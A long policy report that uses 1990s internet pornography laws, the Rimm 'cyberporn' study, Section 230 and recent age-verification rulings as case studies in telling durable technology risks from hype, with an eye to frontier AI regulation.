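# Telling lasting risks from hype: what the regulation of the early internet, driverless cars and coin offerings suggests for frontier AI

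## What a regulator has to judge, and how the judgment goes wrong

Technology regulation is the law and official supervision that governments use to limit the harm done by products, machines and services. Most of it deals with familiar things, such as elevators or aspirin, whose harms officials can count. With a new technology, a legislature or an agency may have to decide whether to ban it, license it or leave it alone when few people have used it and the main evidence is predictions.

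Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has made this a pressing problem for governments. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped prepare, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

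A regulator has to judge how long a danger will last. A durable risk is one whose harm persists or grows after the excitement and money around a technology subside. A transient risk is a feared danger that fades, or never appears, once the technology is in ordinary use. The same warning can contain both. *Locked into the car* (Nic Raghnaill, 2014) quotes the Australian newspaper *The Argus*, which predicted in 1900 that a city full of motors would be like a cotton mill with a boiler factory next door, and that "a machine of steel and brass will delight in killing people". People learned to live with the noise, but road deaths grew with the traffic, to about 1.24 million a year worldwide by the time Nic Raghnaill wrote. A reader in 1900 had no obvious way of telling which prediction would hold up, and needed a signal, meaning something observable at the time that bears on whether a risk will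 last.

The people who speak first about a new technology usually have something at stake. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, traces this to an imbalance in innovation, whose benefits tend to be concrete, immediate and private while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. Inventors and investors therefore know early what they stand to gain, while the people who will be harmed often don't yet know it. Calls for patience can be just as self-interested. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels demanded better evidence to delay regulation. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) also describes the "pacing problem", the established term for the built-in inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change.

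### Hype about dangers

Hype is a claim about a technology, whether a promise or a threat, that goes beyond the evidence for it. Some researchers use the word only for promises. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (2026), a paper on how quantum scientists communicate with non-experts, calls inflated fears "alarmism", but it points out that both kinds of exaggeration can attract funding and steer research, which matters to a regulator. The paper also distinguishes an exaggerated tone from a large amount of media coverage. This distinction is useful because a well-founded warning can get a lot of coverage too.

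Critics of a technology can end up promoting it. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a company's inflated claims in order to condemn them. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, cites an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg pitches investors on the claim that Meta is building astonishingly powerful technology to make people buy things, which Doctorow calls the "mind-control ray". Anyone who campaigns against this technology as a threat to free will has accepted Zuckerberg's claim about its power.

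The same inflated claim about a system could lead one agency to put it in charge of work it cannot do and another to ban a use the system is not capable of. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) argues that overestimating what a technology can do exposes the public to harmful products and enables misguided policy.

A frightening claim can be true even if it came in a wave of excitement. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) treats the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, as an example of the fear that spread after ChatGPT appeared. That may well be a fair account of the mood, but it doesn't settle whether the letter's signatories were right. Self-interested and frightened people are sometimes correct, so an official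 who spots self-interest or fear behind a claim still has to check it.

### Too much, too little, and the wrong rule

A regulator overreacts when it makes a rule that does more harm than it prevents, because the risk was temporary or the rule was too broad. It underreacts when a missing or weak rule lets a lasting risk do avoidable harm.

Hansen and Tickner conclude in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, that false alarms are much rarer than dangers that governments missed. They reviewed 88 health and environmental cases that critics had cited as needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if the authorities had imposed a measure and later science gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more on a scale that climate scientists use) that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. The four cases that met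 both tests were the American response to swine flu in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a corn blight. About a third of the 88 turned out to involve real risks, including acid rain, which had damaged high-elevation spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States. Another third remained scientifically unsettled, and some of the rest had never led to regulation.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the method behind the count labeled risks "real" where nobody had demonstrated harm, for example by taking deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values or by reading a claimed statistical association as a cause. Such criteria could hide false alarms. The count also covers only whether a risk existed, so a rule that addresses a genuine danger but costs ten times what it saves is not counted as a false alarm. This second limitation matters more for the internet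 or finance. Critics had presumably put forward their best examples, so four out of 88 is decent evidence that governments seldom regulate purely imaginary dangers, but weak evidence about whether their rules are too broad.

A regulator can also see a real danger and write a rule for the wrong form of it. British members of parliament came close to this in July 1908, while complaining about the dust raised by motor cars. In Hansard (1908), the record of parliamentary debates, one member asks the government to consider prohibiting any vehicle capable of more than fifteen miles an hour on the level. Another asks it to advise local authorities to tar the roads. John Burns, the minister replying, agreed that speed was a factor but declined to cap it by mechanical means. A Royal Commission had examined and rejected the idea, and Burns, an engineer, knew how people could tamper with the devices.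 Cunnane's *Royal conclusions* recounts that the same commission had found that a well-built road gives off far less dust than a poor one. The commission had also proposed spending motorists' taxes on better roads, and the Chancellor, David Lloyd George, took up that proposal in 1909. A mechanical cap would have restricted every car in the country, even on good roads, to reduce dust that came partly from bad ones.

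People writing rules for AI can make the same mistake. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) reports that Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, has doubts about banning particular AI techniques. Many techniques have both harmless and harmful uses, and others do not match any identifiable harm. Maas would base rules on what systems can do. Bans on particular uses have a better record, but their drafters must first specify exactly what harm they want to prevent, which was difficult in the case of the dust.

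### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes the first half of it: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". The second half is that by the time the need is clear, change has become expensive and slow.

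A young technology is easy to change because its design is unsettled and few people rely on it. But many of its effects appear only once large numbers of people use it, so regulators have little evidence when it would be most useful. By the time the effects are visible, companies and customers depend on the technology and will resist losing it.

Leaded gasoline shows how long that resistance can last. In the early 1920s General Motors and its subsidiaries promoted tetraethyl lead as a fuel additive. It sickened a cluster of workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey; *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports convulsions in 80 percent of the affected workers, and five deaths. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes an April 1925 speech by the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, who warned that the poisoning would spread so gradually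 that leaded fuel would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens". Production paused briefly and resumed. Use peaked in the 1970s and 1980s, when virtually every country added lead to its fuel. The consequences included lost IQ in children and the premature deaths of millions of people. The US Environmental Protection Agency first acted against leaded gasoline in 1972. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* traces the phase-out in New Zealand, which began in 1986 and finished in 1996.

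The case fits Collingridge's account of late control very well, but his account of early ignorance less well. By 1925 five workers had died, and a physiologist had predicted the next fifty years with some accuracy. Officials lacked proof of what small doses would do to the general public. Expert advice then made matters worse. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes how the findings of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. So whether a government "cannot know" early on depends partly on how much proof it requires.

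The dilemma also varies in strength. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that governments did best where the technology was new but the mechanism of harm was familiar, as when a new factory process gives off pollutants that chemists already understand. They did worse where the harm depended on how people would behave in response, or where the technology was a broad and loosely defined set of capabilities. Websites and general-purpose AI both look like harder cases.

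Early control is not always easy either. It is easy when a technology needs something officials can refuse, such as a license or access to public roads. Black and Murray (2019), in *Regulating AI and Machine Learning*, compare radio with the telephone. Marconi demonstrated radio in 1896, and because the airwaves are limited, governments held an international conference on it in 1906. Bell patented the telephone in 1876, but anyone could string more copper wire, and the US federal government did not regulate it until 1910. By then Americans were making 391 calls a day per 1,000 people, up from 37 in 1895.

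Collingridge thought the dilemma could be managed. According to Genus and Stirling, he advised governments to keep several technical options open, to prefer decisions whose mistakes are quick to discover and easy to repair, and to keep monitoring a technology after it is established. Some critics reply that he separated technology from society too sharply, and others could fairly complain that he never said how to decide who counts as affected. Still, his advice applies to regulations as well as technologies, because a statute acquires defenders and a compliance industry, and can be as hard to remove as a product.

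### When a rule has aged badly

People who disagree about the politics of a rule should still be able to check whether it aged badly. They can check whether a court struck it down, or whether the government reversed it or stopped applying it. They can also check whether the feared harm occurred, and whether harm occurred somewhere the rule did not cover.

Each test needs care. A court can strike down a law for reasons unrelated to whether the danger was real, and a rule can stop having effect without being formally repealed. Before 1906 some British roads already had a five-mile-an-hour limit for heavy vehicles. Cunnane writes that this was tolerable only because the authorities rarely enforced it.

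The absence of a feared harm is the easiest result to misread, because the rule may have prevented the harm. Civilian nuclear power was the great technological fear of the 1970s and Collingridge's leading example. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports a death toll far below what people feared. It projects no radiation deaths from Three Mile Island in 1979 and effectively none from Fukushima in 2011, although the Fukushima evacuation killed roughly fifty vulnerable people. Chernobyl killed about 35 people soon after the 1986 accident, with about 4,000 more deaths projected from cancer. By comparison, pollution from American coal plants killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. But the article credits nuclear power's record to precaution, in the form of redundant safety systems in a small number of plants under technically competent operators. The low toll therefore does not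 show that the precautions were needless. The absence of a harm is evidence against a rule only if the harm was also absent where no such rule applied, or after the rule was removed.

A rule can turn out to be wrong and still have been reasonable when officials made it. The American swine flu campaign of 1976, one of Hansen and Tickner's four false alarms, prepared the country for a pandemic that never came, and the measures themselves led to some deaths. Suppose officials had good reason to put the chance of a deadly pandemic at one in ten. Preparing might then have been the right decision every time, even though the pandemic would fail to arrive nine times out of ten. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as predictable once it has happened, makes this hard to accept afterwards. To guard against it in its studies of ignored warnings, the European Environment Agency asked its authors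 to judge each case by the "spirit of the times", according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. By that standard, officials who allowed leaded gasoline in 1925 can be excused for not knowing the eventual toll, but they could have known there was a risk, because Henderson's warning was in *The New York Times*.

This report compares the regulation of internet content from 1995, driverless cars from 2011 and coin offerings (sales of new digital tokens to raise money) from 2016. In each case officials wrote rules amid loud claims, and enough years have passed to see how those rules fared. The feared harms ranged from what children might see on a screen to road injuries and lost savings, so a signal that worked in all three cases is less likely to be specific to one of them. But three cases chosen for their troubled rules cannot establish a general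 law.

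## 1995 to 2009: the alarm over internet pornography and the laws the courts blocked

AP's *Internet Porn Survey Debated* (1995) gives estimates of 10 million to 30 million internet users and adds that no one had worked out how to count them precisely. Some of those users were children, who could reach pornography online. Congress passed two criminal laws to keep children from seeing it, the Communications Decency Act of 1996 and the Child Online Protection Act of 1998. The courts blocked the central part of the first and all of the second before the government could enforce them.

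### Senator Exon's blue book

James Exon, a Democratic senator from Nebraska, attached an early version of the Communications Decency Act to a telecommunications bill in 1994, but that bill did not pass. He introduced the act in February 1995. It extended the rules Congress had written for "dial-a-porn", the paid telephone sex lines of the 1980s, to computer networks. The original text would have made internet access providers criminally liable for any obscene message passing through their systems. Exon and his cosponsor Dan Coats, an Indiana Republican, dropped that provision but kept fines of up to $100,000 and up to two years in prison for anyone who knowingly made "indecent" material available to a person under 18.

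By late spring the bill looked set to fail. *Online Erotica*, the text of Time's July cover story, reports that the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee had planned to move to set it aside. Then Exon asked a friend to download some of the rawest pictures he could find online, put the printouts in a blue folder and invited his colleagues to look at them at his desk. The debate on 14 June lasted about 90 minutes, according to an activists' alert in the Fun_People Archive (1995), and C-SPAN carried it live. Few senators wanted to cast a televised vote that an opponent could call pro-pornography. The measure passed 84 to 16, according to *Constitutional Problems with the Communications Decency Amendment*, an analysis by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group.

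The blue book proved that such pictures were online, but it didn't show how common they were, how hard they were to find, or how many children had seen one. Answering those questions requires a denominator, the total against which harms are counted. Twelve days after the vote, a study seemed to supply one.

### What the 83.5 percent counted

Marty Rimm had carried out the study as an undergraduate in electrical engineering at Carnegie Mellon University. The *Georgetown Law Journal* was about to publish it, and *Time* had an exclusive. The magazine's "Cyberporn" issue, dated 3 July, came out on Monday 26 June. That day Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican with his own bill on the subject, put the study before the Senate. According to the Congressional Record's *Cyberporn* (1995), he said twice that the university had surveyed 900,000 images, "all on the Internet", and that 83.5 percent of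 them were pornographic.

Grassley had run together two counts that had nothing to do with each other.

The 83.5 percent came from Usenet, a worldwide system of public discussion boards called newsgroups. Usenet carried text, so people had to convert pictures into characters to post them and convert them back to view them. Rimm's team looked at the 32 newsgroups whose names began with "alt.binaries", a label for groups that existed to carry files. It classed 17 as pornographic and 15 as not, then counted new picture posts for one week, from 21 to 27 September 1994. It found 4,206 in the pornographic groups and 827 in the others, so the pornographic groups held 83.5 percent of the 5,033 posts. The team mostly sorted posts by the group they appeared in, and opened only twenty pictures a day as a check.

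The 900,000 came from catalog listings that Rimm had gathered from commercial "adult" bulletin boards, private computers that customers dialed over the telephone and usually paid to use. Most of these boards had no connection to the internet when he collected the data. The 917,410 items were written descriptions of files, and his team looked at only about 10,000 actual pictures. He had picked the boards because they sold pornography, so the proportion of pornography on them can't be used to estimate the proportion anywhere else.

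The study actually found that in one week of 1994, about five out of six pictures posted to the Usenet groups that carried files were in pornographic groups. *Time* had printed the two other numbers needed to estimate pornography's share of the whole internet. Pornographic image files made up about 3 percent of Usenet messages, and Usenet made up 11.5 percent of internet traffic, which together give about a third of one percent. *Talking Back to Time* (Rosenberg 1995) reports that Rimm preferred an estimate of 2.5 percent because picture files are much larger than text messages. His estimate seems the better measure of traffic, since the pornographic groups took up 22 percent of Usenet's volume, but it is still less than a thirtieth of the number Grassley gave the Senate.

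An earlier and sounder survey, *A content analysis of pornographic images on the Internet*, found sexual image files in 17 of 4,937 newsgroups in April 1994. But Brian Reid, a researcher at the computer maker Digital Equipment, estimated that between 180,000 and 500,000 people a month visited one popular sex discussion group. At the university whose users Rimm studied, 13 of the 40 most visited newsgroups were sexual. Pornography was a tiny part of what the internet carried but a fairly popular part of what people looked at.

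### How quickly the study fell apart

Some of the doubts came before publication, according to *JournoPorn*, a first-hand account by Mike Godwin, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's staff lawyer (Godwin, 1995). He had seen a summary of the study months earlier and thought its sweeping claims unsupportable. When Philip Elmer-DeWitt, the *Time* writer, called him for comment in the week of 19 June, Godwin asked to see the full text and promised not to leak it. Elmer-DeWitt told him that nobody outside the magazine and the journal could read it first. Godwin also knew, as Elmer-DeWitt apparently did not, that law students edit American law reviews and that no outside expert in statistics or computing had to approve the article. He referred *Time* to Donna Hoffman, a Vanderbilt professor who studied internet use, and she too raised objections before the story ran.

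Once the article was out and the study was no longer secret, critics were able to check it within days. On the afternoon of 26 June, Godwin pointed out on the WELL, a computer conferencing system, that readers would think the 917,410 items were on Usenet. Hoffman and her colleague Thomas Novak posted a long critique on the Web, later reprinted as Hoffman and Novak (2003), *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws*. Rosenberg's newspaper article appeared on 6 July and the AP story on 9 July. In the AP story, Elmer-DeWitt regretted not distinguishing more clearly between the bulletin boards and the internet. He said he had cut a sentence that did so because he had to lose 50 lines and it was one of the clunkiest. 21stC's *Cyberporn study*, from a Columbia University magazine, adds that Grassley took Rimm off the witness list for a Senate hearing after the announcement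 of a formal inquiry into whether Rimm and his advisers had broken academic rules.

The critics also made mistakes. 21stC wrongly says the 83.5 percent came from bulletin boards. McCullagh, in *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, relays Hoffman and Novak's complaint that *Time*'s sentence about the image newsgroups was incorrect, but the sentence matched Rimm's count fairly well. It was misleading because *Time* put it directly after the 917,410 figure. Rosenberg wrote that Rimm had examined 11,576 websites and found only nine with R- or X-rated pictures. But 11,576 was an estimate of the size of the whole Web in December 1994, and Rimm's team had looked for sex-related sites through search engines and lists, so nine is a minimum. These errors don't undermine the main criticism, but a legislator who relied on the rebuttals would also have picked up some wrong numbers.

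### Did the study cause the law?

People often tell the story as if a bogus study had frightened Congress into passing a bad law. Elmer-DeWitt (2015) encourages this account in *Finding Marty Rimm*, where he calls the cover story his worst "by far" and says that Exon and his cosponsor Slade Gorton had "peeked inside a folder of Rimm's findings".

The dates make it unlikely that Rimm's study prompted Exon's amendment. Exon drafted his first version in 1994, and the Congressional Record shows him speaking for the amendment on the Senate floor on 9 June 1995. The Senate adopted it on 14 June, and the study came out on 26 June. Elmer-DeWitt's own 1995 article says the folder held pictures that a friend of Exon's had downloaded. *Time* had mentioned Rimm's research in November 1994, so a senator might conceivably have heard of it before the vote, but the 1995 accounts contain no evidence that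 Exon had seen it.

A weaker version of the story, that the study influenced the law after the Senate vote, is harder to rule out. Exon's amendment still faced opposition in the House. Newt Gingrich, the Speaker, had called it a clear violation of free speech, and Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden had a rival proposal that became Section 230, the law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. The bill went to a conference of both chambers in October, and the Congressional Record lists Exon among the negotiators. In December the House negotiators chose the word "indecent" over the narrower "harmful to minors" by a single vote, so even a small influence could have changed the result. But by then the study had been in disrepute for five months. It probably mattered more that the amendment was part of a rewrite of the country's telephone and cable laws that nearly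 everyone wanted. On the day the Senate adopted the amendment, senators also voted 89 to 11 to close debate on the larger bill, according to the Congressional Record (1995).

A folder of pictures persuaded the Senate, though it did not show how common such material was online. Rimm's number came later and gave people who had already decided something to cite.

### What the Act made criminal, and why the Court struck it down

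President Clinton signed the Act on 8 February 1996. One provision made it a crime to knowingly send an "obscene or indecent" message to someone under 18. Another made it a crime to send minors material describing "sexual or excretory activities or organs" in a way that was "patently offensive" by local community standards, or to display such material where minors could see it. Speakers had a defense if they took reasonable and effective steps to keep minors out, or required a credit card or an adult access code.

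Obscenity is a narrow legal category that the First Amendment does not protect, and distributing it was already a federal crime. Indecency is a much broader category, and adults have a constitutional right to it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and a group of publishers and health organizations sued at once. A panel of three federal judges blocked the indecency provisions in June 1996, and the Supreme Court agreed in *Reno v. ACLU* on 26 June 1997, two years after Grassley's speech.

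Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the Court, accepted that the government has a real interest in protecting children from harmful material, but objected that the law also restricted what adults could say to each other. Somebody posting to a newsgroup or a chat room can't see who is reading and has to assume that at least one reader is under 18, so a ban on indecent speech to minors worked as a ban on indecent speech to anyone. Commercial pornographers could demand a credit card to check ages, but a library, an AIDS charity or a person with a home page couldn't afford to. The Act also didn't define "indecent", and its two provisions used different words for the banned material. Stevens gave the example of a parent who emails birth control information to a 17-year-old at college and could go to prison if the college town found it offensive, even if nobody at home did.

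The government argued that the internet was like broadcasting, where the Court had allowed tighter control of indecency. Stevens replied that broadcast frequencies are scarce and that radio comes into the home uninvited, whereas internet users seldom come across sexual material by accident. He noted that Congress had held no hearings on the provisions, and he called the benefit of censorship "theoretical but unproven". He also said that software parents could use to block material would soon be widely available, and that the government hadn't explained why a less sweeping rule would fail.

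All nine justices thought the Act went too far, though Justice Sandra Day O'Connor and Chief Justice William Rehnquist would have upheld the part covering adults who knew they were addressing only minors. O'Connor compared the law to zoning, which keeps children out of adult shops without closing the shops. She thought the internet of 1997 lacked the age checks to make that work, but she expected this to change. The Court left the ban on obscene messages in place.

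### The second attempt

Congress tried again in October 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, which addressed several of Stevens's points. It covered only commercial communication on the World Wide Web. It also replaced "indecent" with "harmful to minors", which had a three-part definition that exempted anything with serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for minors. Violators faced up to six months in prison and fines of up to $50,000 a day, but website owners had a defense if they checked age by credit card or similar means.

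The ACLU sued again. Hoffman, who had helped expose the flaws in Rimm's study, told the court in *Declaration of Expert Witness Donna Hoffman* that the new law shared some of the old one's problems. She wrote that it would affect an unknown but large and growing number of speakers and readers, and that users were unlikely to come across material they hadn't looked for. Lowell Reed, a federal judge in Philadelphia, blocked the law before it took effect.

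The case reached the Supreme Court twice. In 2002 the justices held that relying on community standards didn't by itself make the law unconstitutional. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* in June 2004 they voted five to four to keep Reed's order in place, on a different ground. When the government restricts lawful speech because of its content, it has to show that no less restrictive means would serve the purpose as well. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought that filtering software, which parents install on a home computer, probably was such a means. Filters let adults read what they like without identifying themselves, and they can block foreign sites, which an American criminal law can hardly reach. One witness had estimated that 40 percent of the harmful material came from abroad. A commission set up by Congress had also rated filters more effective than age checks, giving 7.4 to filters run by the service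 provider and 5.9 to adult ID systems.

Justice Stephen Breyer made a good point in his dissent when he wrote that filters could hardly count as an alternative to acting, because they already existed and were part of the problem Congress was looking at. Filters let some pornography through, block harmless pages, cost money and depend on parents who may not be home. It is fair to ask whether a tool that parents may choose not to use is "as effective" as a law. The Court has since become more sympathetic to age checks, and in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) it upheld a Texas law that requires them.

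Kennedy also worried that the facts in the record were five years old, and he sent the case back for a trial. This finally produced a decent estimate of how much of the web was sexually explicit. The Justice Department demanded samples from the search companies, and Philip Stark, a Berkeley statistician working for the government, estimated that about 1 percent of the pages in Google's and Microsoft's indexes were explicit. The strictest filter he tested blocked about nine in ten of those pages, and looser settings missed far more. In March 2007 Reed permanently struck down the law, which had never taken effect. An appeals court agreed in 2008, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2009.

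### What a careful legislator could have known in mid-1995

The danger was real, and there was evidence of it besides Rimm's study. The *Time* article that Grassley put into the record describes a ten-year-old in New York who followed a stranger's emailed instructions to download a file. He then called his mother, who opened it and found explicit pictures. A *Newsweek* article that Exon added describes a Virginia doctor who found pornography among the files her sons, aged 12 and 15, had been reading.

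No one knew how many children this happened to, and Rimm's study couldn't have helped even if its methods had been perfect, because it had no data on children. Its information about who was looking came from bulletin-board customers with credit cards and from users at a university. The worst fear was that predators would lure children away, and the head of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children counted ten or twelve prominent cases of this in the past year. That was enough to take seriously but too few to estimate a rate.

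There was better evidence that pornography would become easier to find online. Much of the reassurance in 1995 rested on how awkward the technology was, and programmers were already making it easier to use. A 16-year-old told *Time* that the chance of stumbling on such pictures was "unbelievably slim", and *Newsweek* noted that finding them could take a command of arcane codes. But Rimm reported that easier decoding tools were on the way, and the Web, which needed no decoding, had grown from 130 sites in June 1993 to 11,576 eighteen months later. Rimm's team knew of no sexually explicit websites in mid-1994 and listed 123 sex-related ones in March 1995. A legislator who noticed that only awkward technology was protecting children had good reason to expect the risk to last, whatever the current percentage was.

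The rule's legal problems were just as visible. In the same *Time* article, Laurence Tribe, a Harvard constitutional scholar, called it a frontal assault on the First Amendment, and a prosecutor said it wouldn't survive in misdemeanor court. The Congressional Research Service's *Communications Decency Act of 1995, as Passed by the Senate* (1995) examined the constitutional question for Congress. Exon replied that his bill borrowed from dial-a-porn rules the courts had already tested. He was partly right. The Supreme Court threw out a total ban on indecent telephone messages in 1989, but appeals courts later accepted a version that let companies protect themselves by checking age. The comparison failed because telephone sex lines bill their callers and so can ask for a card number, while most people posting on the internet were not businesses and had no way to ask.

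Some less drastic tools were already available. Large services such as America Online blocked the most objectionable newsgroups, and a $50 program called SurfWatch checked addresses against a list of forbidden sites, though one of its own executives admitted that a skilled 16-year-old could switch it off. Existing law also covered the worst material. Federal agents had arrested about 40 people in 14 states for trading child pornography online, and the Justice Department had not asked for new powers.

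Senators who wanted more evidence before creating a new crime could have voted for an alternative that Patrick Leahy of Vermont offered on 14 June. It would have had the Justice Department study whether existing laws were enough and what tools parents could use. According to the activists' alert, nearly all the callers to Senate offices that day supported Leahy's proposal.

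## 1996 to 2026: immunity for platforms and the return of age checks

Cox and Wyden's proposal, now Section 230 of the Communications Act, survived the Supreme Court's 1997 ruling because nobody had challenged it. It has probably shaped the internet more than any of Exon's provisions.

### The lawsuit behind Section 230

Cox and Wyden were reacting to a libel case. Prodigy, an online service that advertised itself as suitable for families, ran a discussion board called Money Talk. In October 1994 an anonymous user accused Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, of fraud in a share offering, and the firm sued Prodigy. (Its founders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

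Under American libel law, a publisher such as a newspaper is liable for any libel it prints, while a distributor such as a bookshop is liable only for material it knew or should have known was libelous. In 1991 a federal judge treated CompuServe, which didn't review its boards, as a distributor. In May 1995 Stuart Ain, a New York judge, treated Prodigy as a publisher because it had content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words and volunteers who could delete posts. So a service that moderated its boards risked liability for any libel it missed, a risk it could avoid by not reviewing posts.

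Section 230 reversed this. Courts may not treat an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else supplied, and a service isn't liable for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. The person who wrote the post stays liable. The law doesn't protect what a company writes itself, and it doesn't bar federal prosecutions or copyright claims. Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018.

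A second case made the protection much wider. Days after the Oklahoma City bombing of April 1995, someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the attack. They listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with them. Callers threatened to kill him, and at one point the calls came about every two minutes. He complained to the company, but more advertisements appeared. He sued, arguing that even if America Online wasn't a publisher, it was a distributor that knew about the posts because he had reported them.

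In *Zeran v. AOL* (November 1997), a federal appeals court ruled against Zeran. It held that distributor liability is a kind of publisher liability, so Section 230 blocks both. The judges worried that if a complaint were enough to make companies liable, they would delete anything that anyone complained about. Other courts followed, so a law meant to let companies moderate without fear also protected companies that did nothing after a warning. In 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that lower courts had gone well beyond the law's text.

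### What the immunity bought and what it cost

Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, argues that Section 230 is valuable because it gets bad lawsuits thrown out as early as possible. Years of evidence-gathering in a libel case can bankrupt a small forum even if it wins. The immunity let people start a review site, or an encyclopedia open to public editing, without first hiring lawyers.

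The bolder claim, that the modern internet couldn't exist without Section 230, is harder to test because we can't observe the same country without the law. Copyright offers the closest comparison. Section 230 never covered it, and in 1998 Congress gave online services narrower protection, which shields them from damages only if they remove infringing material when the owner complains. YouTube grew under that rule, and the European Union has had a similar one for illegal content generally since 2000. This suggests that large platforms could have operated under a duty to respond to complaints. But people do use bogus copyright complaints to get lawful material removed, the kind of abuse the judges in *Zeran* feared.

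The harm fell on people like Zeran. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent men to his home and workplace expecting sex, more than a thousand of them by Herrick's account. Herrick repeatedly asked Grindr to stop it. In 2019 a federal appeals court dismissed his case, largely because of Section 230. He could still pursue the ex-boyfriend, but Grindr, which was best placed to stop the visits, was not liable. This looks like an underreaction, though it resulted more from the court's reading of Section 230 in *Zeran* than from the words Congress wrote.

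Critics also argue that platforms were once "dumb pipes" but now use algorithms to choose what each person sees (The Washington Times, 2026). Experts in the same article warn that without the immunity, platforms would either censor too much or stop moderating altogether, which is roughly the choice Prodigy faced in 1995.

### Reform in late 2026

Congress has mostly introduced bills. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025) would repeal the section two years after enactment. It has sponsors from both parties, including Grassley, who had put Rimm's figure before the Senate thirty years earlier. Its lead Democratic sponsor, Dick Durbin, says in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill to Sunset Section 230 Immunity for Tech Companies* that the threat of repeal would force companies to negotiate, and that otherwise victims could take them to court. The bill had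 not reached the floor when Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, covered it in 2026. Narrower measures have done better. Lawfare, a legal publication, points to the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent.

The courts have moved faster than Congress. Lawyers now often sue over how a company designed its product, such as a feed built to be hard to put down, rather than over individual posts. A New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering children, Medill reports. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health. According to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*, Meta asked the judge to throw out that verdict, arguing that the woman was addicted to other people's content, not the platforms themselves. The argument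 is serious because a feed can't be addictive without content, but it would also protect almost any design choice from lawsuits.

In August 2026 a federal appeals court in California weakened the immunity further by holding that a company that loses a Section 230 argument early in a case can't appeal until the case is over. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation that services of every size will now have to fight long and costly lawsuits. If Masnick is right about what the immunity is for, this ruling may damage it more than some of the bills would. But in July another appeals court kept Texas from enforcing a law that made platforms monitor and filter content, although Calvert (2026), in *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas*, warns that the dissenting judge would have undermined Section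 230.

### Age checks return

After *Ashcroft*, legislators had good reason to think that courts would block any law requiring age checks online. Louisiana passed one anyway in 2022, and Texas followed in 2023. The Texas law requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults, for example from a government ID, if more than a third of the site's material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult industry, sued. According to Tech Policy Press's *Supreme Court Ruling Shifts Ground on Online Age Verification and Free Speech*, the trial judge found the aim legitimate but the law unconstitutional, partly because Texas had less restrictive and more effective options.

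On 27 June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. The main dispute was over how strictly courts should review such a law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) explains the two standards. Strict scrutiny, the test applied in *Ashcroft*, requires the government to use the least restrictive means of achieving its aim, and laws seldom survive it. Intermediate scrutiny requires the law to serve an important interest without being substantially broader than necessary.

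Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny. Minors have no constitutional right to material that is obscene for minors, so a state may keep it from them. It may do so by making people prove their age, as shops already do, and Thomas regarded the burden on adults as a side effect. Under this test it didn't matter that filtering software might work as well or better.

He wrote that the 1990s laws in the earlier cases made speech a crime and offered age checks only as a defense, so in effect they banned material that adults were entitled to see. He also wrote that *Reno* and *Ashcroft* concerned an earlier internet. In 1999, two in five American households had home internet access, while 95 percent of teenagers now have access to a smartphone.

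Justice Elena Kagan and two colleagues thought the Court had used the wrong standard. The Court had applied strict scrutiny to laws like this four times before, she wrote, and Texas's law regulates speech directly, because it applies to a site according to how much sexual material is on it. An adult who wants to look at lawful material has to give identifying information to a website, which might sell it or lose it to hackers. Some adults will stay away, which is a real loss even without a ban. She thought the law might well pass strict scrutiny, but she objected that Texas hadn't had to show that no less restrictive method would work.

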